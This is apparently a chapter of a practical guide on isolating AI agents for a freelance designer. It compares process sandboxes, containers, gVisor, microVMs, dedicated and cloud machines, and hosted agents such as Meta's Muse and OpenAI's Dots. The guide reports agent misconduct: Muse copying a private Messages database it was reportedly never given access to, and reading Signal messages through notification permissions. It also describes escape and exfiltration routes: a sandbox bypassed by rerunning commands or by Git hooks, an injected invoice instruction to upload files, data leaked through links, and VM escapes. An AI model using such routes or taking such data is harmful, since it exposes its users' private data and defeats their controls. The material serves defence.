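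Claude Code can also run commands outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, it shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the designer may approve because she wants the job finished. Anthropic provides a setting to turn off each behaviour. To use the sandbox on Windows, users have to run Claude Code inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows.

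The alternative is to sandbox the whole agent. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, still a research preview, runs all of Claude Code under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions, so they also cover its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. The runtime blocks all network access and nearly all file writes until the user configures it. However, Claude Code has to write to its own settings folders. Anthropic warns that a session that can change certain files there could add hooks or servers that run unrestricted the next time someone starts Claude Code without the runtime, and it advises users to block writes to those files.

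A container or a virtual machine also encloses the whole agent. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for unsupervised sessions. This applies to the designer, because she can't watch her agent all day.

### Docker Sandboxes

Docker, the company whose software made containers popular, offers a free product called Docker Sandboxes for isolating agents. Despite Docker's history, each sandbox is a microVM with its own Linux kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers:

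- **Hypervisor.** Programs in the microVM cannot see the host's processes or files outside what the user shares. The agent can act as administrator inside, because the protection doesn't depend on limiting its rights there.
- **Network.** Each sandbox has a separate network, and a program on the host checks outbound traffic against a list of rules.
- **Docker Engine.** The sandbox has its own copy of the software that builds and runs containers, so the agent never needs the host's copy.
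- **Workspace.** The user can share no folder, share one that the agent may edit directly, or, for projects kept in the version-control system Git, let the agent work on a separate copy.
- **Credentials.** A credential proxy, a program outside the sandbox, adds the keys for AI services to approved requests.

The layers have exceptions, some of them on by default. The command that starts an agent shares the current folder unless the user names another one. Supported agents also share a folder of skills with the host. Docker forwards requests to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds keys for logging in to servers. The keys stay on the host, but a program in the sandbox can request logins with them. If the user registers MCP servers to run locally through Docker's gateway, they run on the host, outside the microVM, so Docker Sandboxes doesn't enclose every part of an agent either.

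The option to work on a copy stops the agent from changing the original project, but the agent can still read everything in the project's folder, including files that Git ignores. If the designer's tax return were in that folder, the agent could still read it, though it couldn't delete the original.

This is Docker's account of its own product. Docker is unusually open about the exceptions, which makes the account useful for configuring a sandbox, but it contains no test results.

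### Containment on Windows

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2, 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that lets developers declare which files and network destinations an agent may use, while Windows enforces the limits. Two options were due in early preview shortly afterwards. Process isolation restricts a program within the user's own session, and session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account. Microsoft listed microVMs, Linux containers and a connection to its cloud computers for agents as later additions.

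MXC became generally available on October 7, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. It now offers four types of container, which are at different stages:

- Process containers are the lightest. They use AppContainer, an existing Windows mechanism for restricting applications, and rely on Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. They would refuse the tax return in the way described above for process restrictions.
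- Session containers exist only on Windows. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that they have their own desktop and clipboard, so an agent can operate graphical programs without touching the user's screen.
- WSL containers run Linux tools. The underlying WSL Containers feature became generally available on September 29, as Mynavi News' *Microsoft、「WSL Containers」を一般提供 Docker DesktopなしでLinuxコンテナを実行可能に* (2026) reports. Open Source Watch's *Windows Developers get a Built-In Linux Container Runtime* explains that Windows creates a Linux virtual machine for each container session.
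- MicroVMs remain experimental. Microsoft intends them for riskier work, such as running untrusted code or processing sensitive data.

Developers can set MXC to block forbidden operations, block and record them, or only record them. The record-only mode helps developers find out what an agent needs, but it does not sandbox the agent. Only process containers on Windows produce these records. Central controls for companies were still due "soon" when *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) covered the release.

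The designer can use MXC only with agents whose developers have built it in, as GitHub has for Copilot and OpenAI for Codex. The developer also decides how much of the agent runs inside MXC. According to Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, MXC can contain just the code a model generates, or plugins and tools, or the entire agent. A product could support MXC and still leave its file tools outside, which is the same gap as in Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

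### A comparison of five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined how five sandbox products were built and maintained in May 2026. They installed all five on one rented Linux server and used each with its default settings. Arrakis, e2b and microsandbox use microVMs, and Daytona uses containers. They tested gVisor as a standalone product.

The study assumes that one operator runs untrusted code, such as scripts written by an AI agent, on a machine the operator trusts. This resembles the designer's situation. The study excludes attacks between customers who share a server, attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of the processor, and attempts to break out using unpublished flaws. It therefore describes exposure and maintenance, but does not show whether a determined attacker would get out.

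The comparison uses six measurements: how much of the host a sandbox can access, what it reveals about the host, whether the operator can add further protections, which flaws researchers have published, how quickly fixes arrive, and how thoroughly the developers search for flaws by fuzzing (feeding software large amounts of unexpected input). The table gives some of the results.

| Product | Type and engine | Checks that revealed host details, of 28 | Kinds of system call made to the host | Flaws published in the engine over two years | State of updates, May 2026 |
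|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM, Firecracker | 0 | 13 | 2 | Self-hosted version unchanged for 399 days; hosted version unknown |
| microsandbox | MicroVM, libkrun | 0 | 25 | 0, not ranked | New engine version every one to three months |
| arrakis | MicroVM, Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | 8 | 2 | Engine unchanged for at least 471 days |
| gVisor | Kernel in user space | 2 | 41 | 3 | Current |
| Daytona | Container, runc | 10 | 62 | 4 | Current |

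The system calls are the ones each sandbox's own software made to the host's kernel while a short Python data script ran 100 times. The microVMs made the fewest kinds of system call because their guest kernels handled most of the work. Daytona revealed the most about the host, including its disks' serial numbers, because a container reads much of this information from the kernel it shares with the host.

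Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that every architectural measure clearly separates the three types, but one of their own counts fits this badly. They checked for 14 kernel features that earlier attacks had used, and found 5 within reach in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in arrakis. Microsandbox and Daytona aren't necessarily equally dangerous, because the kernel that a script reaches first in a microVM belongs to the guest. But the counts vary so much among the microVMs that knowing a product is a microVM is less informative than the conclusion implies.

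The kinds of flaw are more informative than the number published, because four in runc, three in gVisor and two in Firecracker are too few to rank the products. All four runc flaws could let a program inside a container affect the host, while none of the gVisor flaws could. Both Firecracker flaws crossed the boundary to the host, though neither was shown to allow a takeover. This happened even though Firecracker allowed the fewest kinds of system call of any product in the study whose filter was readable. Allowing fewer kinds of system call limits which code an attacker can reach, but that code can still contain mistakes.

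Containers are also exposed to flaws in the kernel they share. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 in all five engines together. Many of those kernel flaws would not help an attacker in a container, but nobody can check each one. A microVM or gVisor stops an attacker from using most of them against the host.

The products differed more in how promptly their engines were updated than in how quickly the engines' developers wrote fixes. Cloud Hypervisor's developers published fixes on the day they announced a flaw. Arrakis, which depends on Cloud Hypervisor, stayed on a version from February 2025 while 12 newer ones appeared, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona has the weakest type of isolation here, but its normal installation included all the recent fixes to runc. So a well-designed sandbox with an engine that is no longer updated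 may be a worse choice than its type suggests, and the designer should check when a product's engine was last updated before relying on it.

Daytona is a poorly protected example of a container, because it starts every container in privileged mode and gives operators no way to restore most of the usual Linux protections. A carefully configured container would do better on that measure. The study also left out Docker Sandboxes, MXC and process restrictions such as Seatbelt, and it ran on a Linux server, so the designer can't use it to judge how a sandbox on her laptop compares.

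#### Why an inconclusive result is not a pass

Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded each check as a pass, a fail, a partial pass, inconclusive or skipped, and did not count inconclusive results as passes or fails. Seven of their 140 checks for revealed information were inconclusive. In one of these, a program in the sandbox tried to find out whether a system-call filter applied to it, and got the same answer as the test program on the host. This could have meant that the sandbox was exposing the host's value, or that two separate systems happened to have the same setting.

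For the same reason, Andronchik and Lokhmakov left libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, out of their ranking by published flaws. It had none, but they also found no academic study of it, and its developers run no public fuzzing. The code may be excellent, or few people may have looked for flaws, so the lack of published flaws is not good evidence that microsandbox is secure.

By contrast, gVisor's record of no published escapes in the period carries more weight, because an automated fuzzer continuously searches it for flaws and publishes what it finds. It was the only product the study rated as resistant to escape without a caveat. No microVM in the set had public, continuous fuzzing, so the operator has to choose between a microVM's stronger type of boundary and gVisor's better-tested code.

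### Start-up time and memory

Process restrictions add almost no startup time, because the script runs as an ordinary program with extra rules. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox adds minimal overhead and slightly slows work on some files, but gives no figures.

A virtual machine has to start a kernel before it can run the guest's code. Documentation for Nanvix, one of two experimental microVMs in MXC, lists a startup time of about 100 milliseconds and memory use of about 100 MB. The startup time is the developers' own figure and depends on restoring a saved state, which works only on Windows. On Linux, Nanvix has to start from scratch every time.

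Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded how much memory each microVM made available to its guest, but not how long the products took to start. On their server, which had 64 GB of memory, the default was about 0.5 GB for both e2b and microsandbox and about 19 GB for arrakis, which is more than many laptops have in total. These figures are the memory available to each guest, not the memory the microVMs used.

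Start-up time hardly matters for a job that the designer runs once a month, whether it is a tenth of a second or half a minute, but it does matter to companies that start a fresh sandbox for every request. Memory could matter to her, since the agent's microVM shares the laptop with her design software.

### Graphics, desktop programs, Mac software and nested containers

Some tasks rule out the type of sandbox that would otherwise be the best choice.

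A virtual machine cannot normally use the host's graphics processor. It needs either the whole device or special drivers that pass its work to the host, and those drivers add privileged code that handles requests from inside the sandbox. Open Source Watch reports that WSL Containers can run work on the graphics processor in Windows. Often only a locally run model needs the graphics processor, not the agent. The designer could then run the model on the host, keep the agent in a microVM and permit a single connection between them. Docker's network rules can allow such a connection.

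Desktop programs need a screen, and Claude Code uses the user's real desktop when it controls them by clicking and typing. The shell sandbox doesn't restrict these actions, and Anthropic relies on a permission prompt for each application. On Windows, a session container gives the agent its own desktop. On other systems, the usual solution is to install both the program and the agent in a full virtual machine and keep personal accounts out of it.

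Mac software limits the choice further, because most microVM products run Linux, which cannot run Mac programs. The owner can restrict the program with Seatbelt or run a second copy of macOS in a full virtual machine on the Mac. A Seatbelt profile strict enough to be useful may stop a large commercial program from working. If the designer's old invoices are in a Mac-only format, exporting them to PDF before the session is easier than either option.

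Programmers often want their agents to start containers, which can undo the isolation around the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is incompatible with Docker's commands, so Anthropic tells users to run those commands outside it. Letting a sandboxed program send instructions to the host's Docker Engine is no better, since whoever controls that engine in effect controls the host. Docker Sandboxes avoids the problem by running a separate engine inside a microVM.

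Putting one sandbox inside another can also weaken the inner one. Bubblewrap often can't work normally inside a container, so Claude Code has a special mode for this case. Anthropic says the mode considerably weakens security and should be used only where the outer container already gives enough protection. Arrakis has a related problem because, by default, it gives programs in the sandbox access to the processor's virtualisation features so that they can run their own virtual machines. Few agents need this, and it exposes more of the host's privileged code.

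### The designer's choice

| Type | What enforces the limit | What must be free of exploitable flaws | What it leaves open | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock, AppContainer) | The host's kernel | The host's kernel and the rules | Anything the rules allow, and any part of the agent outside them | Short, supervised sessions; Mac software |
| Container | The kernel it shares with its host | That kernel, the runtime and the settings | Shared folders and details of the host | Work that needs its own installed software and involves little sensitive data |
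| Kernel in user space (gVisor) | A second kernel that runs as a program | That kernel, then the few parts of the host's kernel it uses | Shared folders and a few details of the host | Untrusted scripts on a Linux computer |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the processor | The hypervisor, a few virtual devices and the processor | Shared folders, connections and logged-in accounts | Unsupervised sessions; running containers inside |
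| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | The hypervisor, many virtual devices and the processor | The same as a microVM, and often the clipboard | Desktop programs; other operating systems |

Outbound traffic and online accounts need limits of their own in every row.

For the invoice-matching session, the designer should put the whole agent in a microVM, and Docker Sandboxes would do. The main reason is that a microVM starts with none of her files and she adds one folder. If she forgets something, the agent fails to find an invoice, which she will notice. Claude Code's built-in sandbox starts with almost the whole disk readable, so she would have to think of every folder worth hiding, and she may never find out if she missed one. A microVM also protects against rare kernel flaws, though this is a secondary benefit.

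She should make a new folder, copy the month's invoices and the bank statement into it, and specify that folder when she starts the sandbox. She shouldn't use shortcuts or links instead of copies, because Docker warns that one kind, a hard link, lets the agent change the original file. She should also turn off shared skills and login keys for servers, and connect no MCP servers, because she doesn't need any of them. Once she has checked the finished spreadsheet, she can delete the sandbox along with everything the agent installed.

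If her laptop has too little memory for a microVM, a reasonable second choice is to run all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime and block it from reading anything in her home folder except the copies and its own settings. Her protection would then depend on her rules being complete, so she should stay at the laptop while it runs. The session that fills in web forms should run in a separate sandbox that never contains the invoices.

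## Choosing the computer: your own, a separate one, a rented one or the vendor's

A microVM on the designer's laptop suits a job she starts herself once a month, but it doesn't suit an assistant that should always be available, because the agent stops whenever she closes the lid. She could instead give the agent its own computer, rent one in a data centre, or use an agent whose vendor supplies the computer.

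| Place | Who controls it | What a compromised agent exposes | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on the owner's computer | The owner | Shared folders and logged-in accounts, plus the rest of the computer if the hypervisor has an exploitable flaw | The owner, for the computer, the hypervisor and the guest system |
| Dedicated machine | The owner | Everything on that machine, its accounts, and any device it can reach on the home network | The owner |
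| Rented cloud machine | The provider controls the hardware and hypervisor, and the owner controls the rest | Everything on that machine and its accounts | The provider up to the hypervisor, the owner inside the virtual machine |
| Hosted cloud computer | The vendor, apart from the connections and permissions that the user sets | Every account the user connected, plus the vendor's own systems if the agent escapes | The vendor |

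Many people choose based on the last column. Microsoft explains that when a vendor manages the agent, security depends mostly on which accounts people connect and what data the agent may use. People who host an agent themselves are also responsible for the machine, the add-ons and everything the agent stores.

SkyPilot, an open-source project, ranks a cloud machine above a dedicated Mac mini and calls it the strongest isolation. The project has an interest in this ranking because its software sets up cloud machines and launches programs on them. It argues that a new cloud machine holds none of the owner's files or logins, but the same is true of a newly erased Mac mini. The cloud machine's advantage is that it isn't on the home network, while the Mac mini doesn't share its processor with strangers' programs.

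### What physical separation adds, and what it doesn't

Two physical computers share no kernel, memory or disk. If a script takes over the whole operating system of a dedicated machine, it can't reach the designer's files by breaking out of a hypervisor, because they are on different hardware. Hypervisor flaws are rare, but Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* reports that in early July 2026 a researcher found one, called Januscape, in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines.

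The two computers may still share a home network, where any device can normally try to connect to any other. An attacker could use the agent's machine to look for shared folders on the laptop or a router that still has its factory password.

The owner's accounts are a bigger problem. If the designer signs in to the new machine with her usual Apple, Google or Microsoft account, it may start downloading her files, photos, messages and saved passwords. If she unlocks her password manager there, the agent could reach every login stored in it. Each website she logs in to also leaves a session cookie, a token that keeps the browser logged in, which a script can copy.

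Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., kept a Mac mini for testing new agents. After he installed Meta's Muse on it, Muse suggested an article based on a private text conversation. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Aten found Muse copying the Mac's Messages database and that it had reached row 187,462. He says he never gave it full disk access, and how it got in was unclear at the time. But Muse could copy the messages only because his test machine held his message history.

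The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini for the same purpose. SkyPilot quotes him as still uneasy about giving OpenClaw his private data and keys. His concern is justified, because a separate computer protects only the data and keys that its owner keeps off it.

### Setting up a dedicated machine

An old laptop will usually do, because the model runs on its provider's servers. The designer should set it up in this order:

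1. Install the operating system from scratch. She erases the disk, installs a fresh copy and declines any offer to transfer data from her old computer. Then she installs all updates and creates a user account without administrator rights for the agent.
2. Create new online accounts. The agent gets its own email address and its own key for the model, with a spending limit. Her main mailbox can be the recovery address for these accounts, but never the other way round, or whoever controls the agent could reset her password.
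3. Turn off synchronisation, including cloud storage, messages, photos, browser profiles and any clipboard shared between devices. She installs no password manager and copies files across only when a job needs them.
4. Put the machine on a separate network segment, a part of the home network that cannot connect to the other parts. The router's guest Wi-Fi is the easiest way. Some guest networks only have a different password, so she should check that hers really blocks access to her other devices.
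5. Arrange remote access that isn't open to the internet.
6. Take a first snapshot, before the agent logs in to anything or reads anything from outside.

Many OpenClaw owners have set up remote access insecurely. SkyPilot cites researchers who found more than 21,000 copies whose control program anyone on the internet could reach. An owner can prevent this by setting the control program to accept connections only from the machine it runs on, then connecting from her laptop through an SSH tunnel, which is encrypted.

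A tunnel keeps out strangers who scan the internet for open machines. It protects less against a malicious website in her own browser, because it gives the control page an address on her laptop. OpenClaw has had a flaw that let malicious websites steal its tokens and send it commands. SkyPilot argues that the tunnel avoids flaws of this kind, but closing the tunnel after use and keeping OpenClaw up to date would be safer.

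A guest network that works properly also stops the laptop from reaching the agent's machine. For occasional jobs, the designer can plug in a screen and keyboard. Otherwise, she can use a virtual private network that both computers join through outgoing connections, with a rule that lets the laptop contact the agent's machine but not the reverse. Opening a port on the router would be quicker, but it would expose the machine to the whole internet.

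A physical computer has no snapshot button, so she copies the whole disk to an external drive and then unplugs it. A copy made at this point contains no tokens for the agent's accounts and no instructions planted by a stranger. Later backups need more care. Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves out credentials, while a backup of its entire settings folder includes them.

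### Renting a cloud machine

Renting a machine takes care of some of these steps. The provider supplies a clean system on a network separate from the designer's home network, and she can take a snapshot or delete the whole machine with one command. SkyPilot recommends deleting the machine after a compromise, since that's much easier than working out what an intruder touched on a laptop.

Remote access needs more attention on a cloud machine, because the machine often has a public address from the moment it starts. The owner has to log in over SSH, and that login is normally reachable from the internet. SkyPilot describes its set-up as having no exposed ports, which is true of OpenClaw's control page but normally not of SSH. The SSH login should require a key file instead of a password and, where possible, accept connections only from the owner's address.

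Cloud providers can also give a machine rights over the customer's cloud account, for example to create more machines. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need these rights, and a thief could use them to run up a large bill.

The weak point is maintenance. The provider patches the hypervisor, but the designer has to update Linux and the agent herself. Given OpenClaw's record of vulnerabilities, a copy that she sets up and never updates will soon be unsafe.

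### How Muse works

Meta's Muse, which launched on September 8, 2026, does all of this work for the user. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed Muse assuming the agent may be under attack. Sheasha is an engineer and vice president at Meta, so this is the company's own account.

Each user of Meta's Muse gets a Linux virtual machine with its own browser and storage, while the model runs on other servers. Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts* reports that each user has two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, based on hardware details that two users got Muse to output. It roughly estimates that one physical server could hold up to 256 users.

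Meta divides the virtual machine into two parts. The runtime, the user's workspace and all the agent's tools are in a container with its own file tree and network connection. The security services and the user's credentials are outside the container but in the same virtual machine. An administrator inside the container has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. A filter blocks some system calls, including io_uring, and programs in the container cannot change the machine's network settings.

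Suppose the designer has connected her email and asks Muse to send a payment reminder:

1. The app on her phone connects to her virtual machine and passes the request to the runtime in the container.
2. The runtime sends text to the model. A separate security service with its own models checks what goes to the model and what comes back, looking for prompt injection and other threats.
3. The model replies with a command to send the email. The runtime prepares the request using a stand-in for the login token, because the agent never has the real one.
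4. Sentinel, a program outside the container, checks the request before it can leave. It either finds a permission that already covers the action or asks the designer.
5. Another service outside the container swaps the stand-in for the real token, and the request goes to her email provider.

AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* describes the swap in the last step. Payments work similarly, with a one-time card number for each purchase. David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, has said that Sentinel's questions go to the user without passing through the model. If they did pass through it, an injected instruction could make a harmful action sound harmless.

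A user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with low-risk tasks the user has already authorised (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

This is a much better design than a rule in a prompt, since the agent can't remove Sentinel's check or read the password it is using. But the inner boundary is only a container, so the agent shares a kernel with Sentinel and the service that holds the credentials, and a flaw in that kernel could expose both. Docker Sandboxes instead keeps its credential proxy outside the agent's virtual machine. Sentinel also lets through any mistake that falls within a permission, such as sending a reminder to the wrong client.

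The outer boundary around the virtual machine protects Meta itself and other users' agents, and it needed urgent repairs before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws that could let a Muse agent out of its virtual machine. At least one could have allowed an ordinary user to read sensitive internal databases. According to Punto Informatico, Januscape was among the flaws.

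Three Meta executives confirmed a "sudden spike" in reported escapes in an internal post and wrote that repair work began on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch. Besides fixing the flaws, the teams reduced what agents could reach inside Meta and restricted which network addresses Muse's servers could contact, so a future escape should do less damage. One anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that some protections were "half-baked" and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Koebler describes no breach through these flaws. Meta now offers $300,000 to anyone who finds another way to escape.

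### What Meta can see

Sheasha writes that the virtual machine sends out limited data for running the model and for telemetry (technical reports that software sends to its maker). This can still be a lot of data, since it includes the text of every email that the model on Meta's servers has to process.

Meta could also look inside the virtual machine. AI Central points out that company policy, not encryption, keeps employees away from users' data, and Singleton has acknowledged that access is technically possible. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises not to share conversations or stored data with its advertising systems. It does train its models on users' interactions unless they opt out, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* found the training setting switched on by default.

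Meta has promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says he helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging service Signal, to work on it. At the launch in September, Meta said this version would arrive "later this year", but no news of its release had appeared by early December 2026. Users should therefore assume that Meta is technically able to read what they give Muse.

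Even when it arrives, its security will depend on the details. Meta built an earlier system, Private Inference, to let AI process WhatsApp messages inside protected hardware without Meta being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes several flaws that broke this privacy promise. Trail of Bits found them before the launch, and Meta fixed them all. Muse's model servers would need similar protection, because encrypting the virtual machine will not be enough if those servers still receive readable text.

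### How Dots differ

OpenAI's Dots also get a cloud computer each, but OpenAI limits what a Dot can do partly by who started the work. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), a Dot doing background research that nobody asked for has only read-only tools and cannot send messages, change anything in connected apps or control a browser. Any action that follows from the research must pass separate checks, purchases need the user's approval, and users have to change passwords themselves.

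This applies the principle of least privilege, because the agent loses the ability to act when no one has given it a task. For other work, users can set their own rules, and an automatic review makes some of the permission decisions. Engadget reports that a personal user's ChatGPT settings determine whether OpenAI trains its models on that user's Dots, and that OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default.

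A user can also give a Dot access to her own computer, to fetch files or browse the web. That removes much of the protection of running it on a cloud computer. If the designer allowed this access, an instruction hidden in an email could lead the Dot to fetch her tax return from the laptop, even though it read the email in OpenAI's data centre. Uploading the few files the Dot needs takes longer but keeps the laptop out of its reach.

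Muse has a similar gap in its apps for phones and Macs. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* describes tests that Reuters ran with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. On an Android phone, Muse read Signal messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Apple has since closed the route on Macs. The virtual machine did not protect the messages in these tests because Muse got them from the user's own devices.

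### The dispute over hosted agents

Zuckerberg argues for hosting because most people will never run a secure server. He told Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* that he doesn't expect billions of people to buy a Mac Studio, a powerful desktop computer, and configure it at home. The 21,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw support his argument. So does the rush before Muse's launch, when several security teams at Meta worked nights and weekends on flaws that the owner of a home server might never have heard of.

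Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, says that agents can improve privacy. In Open to Debate's *Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?*, he gives the example of an ordinary person who uses a six-word prompt to opt out of all data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information.

The best-known critic is Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief. The Week's *Muse* reports that he called it "totally insane" to give an agent access to so much personal data. Dir.bg's *Бивш шеф по сигурността на Meta определи AI агента Muse* summarises his reasoning from a podcast interview. A mailbox holds years of private correspondence and documents with details such as passport numbers, and some people also give an agent their password vault. Meta answered that each Muse runs in a virtual machine isolated from other users' agents. It also conceded that no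 automated system is perfect, and advised people to review what Muse does and grant only the access they are comfortable with.

Meta's answer addresses only part of the criticism. Keeping users apart stops one person's agent from reading another's mail, but Stamos objects to giving any agent access to so much. His objection would also apply to an OpenClaw assistant on a Mac mini with the same mailbox and password vault.

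Hosting concentrates the risk. Someone who breaks into a home server gets one household's accounts, while a flaw in Muse's shared systems could expose a large part of a service with more than 10 million downloads. In Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari*, the security researcher Patrick Wardle argues that a failure of the boundary between Muse's virtual machines and Meta's own systems would reach much further than an ordinary app flaw. Wardle himself had found a flaw that let other programs on a user's computer control that person's Muse.

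Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who debated Chilson, objects to the access itself. She argues that an agent needs the user's contacts, calendar, credit card and browser to book a birthday dinner, and that this is enough to impersonate the user. Meta's one-time cards and hidden passwords reduce that danger, but Muse can still act in the user's name. Meta maintains the system, but its terms make users responsible for what the agent does, according to The Straits Times.

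Nobody has published figures showing which arrangement leads to more harm. The count of exposed OpenClaw copies doesn't show how many were broken into, and Muse is only three months old. For someone who won't install updates, a hosted agent is probably safer than a home server with the same accounts connected. Connecting fewer accounts reduces the risk in both cases, probably by more than the choice of computer does.

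### What the designer should choose

The monthly invoice-matching job should stay in the microVM on her laptop. It doesn't need a computer that is always on, and every other option would give her another machine to look after or another company to trust. The form-filling session can stay on the laptop too, since she has to be there to approve the submissions.

She would need a different setup if she wanted an agent to watch for invoicing problems every day. According to OpenAI's account in TechSpot, one early tester's Dot noticed an invoice he had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. To do the same for her, an agent would normally need access to her main mailbox, which she has marked "withhold".

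A second mailbox avoids this problem. She can set a rule that forwards a message only if it comes from a known supplier or client and mentions an invoice, so password-reset links stay in her main mailbox. The agent connects to the second mailbox with permission to read but not to send. She can also give it a list of finished jobs so it can tell which ones she hasn't billed.

If she is willing to install updates every week or so, her old laptop can run this agent, set up in the order above. If she isn't, she should use a hosted agent rather than a rented server, because the vendor will install the updates she would forget. She should switch off training on her data and refuse the hosted agent any access to her laptop. With Muse, she should use the website instead of the Mac app, and deny it access to notifications if she installs it on her phone. Wherever the agent runs, she should keep the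 second mailbox free of mail from clients who haven't agreed to share their data with the model's provider.

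## Keeping sensitive data and credentials out, and limiting what can leave

The microVM on the designer's laptop starts with none of her files. To match invoices, the agent needs the invoices and a connection to its model. The form-filling session also needs logins and access to websites. She deliberately weakens the isolation with each file, login and connection she adds, so she can decide how much access to give.

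### The two conditions for a leak

An agent can leak a secret only if it can both read the secret and send it somewhere, so removing either ability prevents the leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, adds a third condition, exposure to untrusted content, because an attacker needs some way to give the agent instructions. The designer has little control over that content, since other people write some of what the agent reads, such as invoices. An agent can also leak a secret by mistake, without an attacker.

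Willison points out that an agent can send data out by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click, because the web address can contain the data. An agent with no email account could still put the designer's bank balance into a link in its report.

Suppose she limits the files but leaves the internet open. The microVM holds a month of invoices and a bank statement, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload the whole folder to a "backup" site. If the agent follows it, the attacker gets her bank statement, even though the file limits worked as intended and kept the agent from opening her tax return.

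Limiting only the network fails in a less obvious way. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, runs the agent's commands in a sandbox. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in the public register of software flaws, describes how versions before 2.5 let the agent write to Git's settings, including hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance when a programmer saves a new version of the code. Git could then run the agent's script outside the sandbox, where the network limits didn't apply. The register listed no known attacks in February 2026, and Cursor has fixed the flaw.

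### Giving the agent files

A live shared folder is the most convenient way to give an agent files, but also the least protective. The agent and the owner work on the same files, and Docker warns that no boundary separates the agent's edits from the host. If the agent deletes an invoice, the invoice disappears from the owner's laptop too.

A read-only folder protects the originals from changes, so the agent needs somewhere else to put its results, such as a second folder or temporary storage that disappears when the session ends. Read-only access doesn't keep the files secret, though. Anthropic's *Secure deployment* warns that even read-only access to a programming project can expose credentials, since projects often contain files of passwords and keys, and suggests copying only the files the agent needs.

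The owner can also let the agent change a separate copy and then choose which changes to keep. With Docker's version, which works only for Git projects, no changes reach the original until the owner fetches and merges them. An overlay filesystem works similarly for any folder. The agent appears to edit the original files, but the system records its changes in a separate layer that the owner can inspect, apply or discard.

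Both methods leave the originals readable. The designer's folder of copied invoices is cruder, but it needs no special software, and the agent can read only what she put there.

The last option is to hand over single files on request. In SideKernel, Prasakis's Mac sandbox, the agent can run a command to request a file from the host. Once the user approves the transfer in a window outside the sandbox, SideKernel copies in only that file. Docker Sandboxes can also copy in a single file, but the user has to type the command on the host.

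SideKernel's method needs fewer steps, but an injected instruction can also trigger a file request. The agent might ask for the designer's tax return "to check a VAT number" while she is waiting for it to finish. She has a fair chance of noticing, because a file name is much easier to judge than a forty-line script. If she shares a second folder instead, she won't see requests for the individual files in it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells staff to share extra folders only when the agent really needs them, since each one widens what the agent can read or change.

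### How a shared folder can carry harm back

The flaw in Cursor is one example of a wider problem with live shared folders. An agent inside a sandbox writes a file, and the owner's own software later runs it outside the sandbox. The agent can therefore cause harm outside the sandbox without breaking out of it.

Programming projects contain many files that can do this. Build scripts run when a programmer turns source code into a working program. Editor settings can start tasks when someone opens the project, and an AI agent's settings can contain commands that run when a session starts. Git hooks are especially easy to miss because, as Docker notes, they don't appear in the list of changes that programmers normally review. Docker advises treating everything the agent has changed as if it came from an untrusted stranger, and checking it before running anything.

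NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* is stricter. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, wants sandboxes to block agents from changing any agent configuration file, even inside the workspace. Users shouldn't be able to approve exceptions and should have to make any changes to those files by hand. This is sensible because a user who is tired of prompts could easily approve a harmless-looking change to a settings file.

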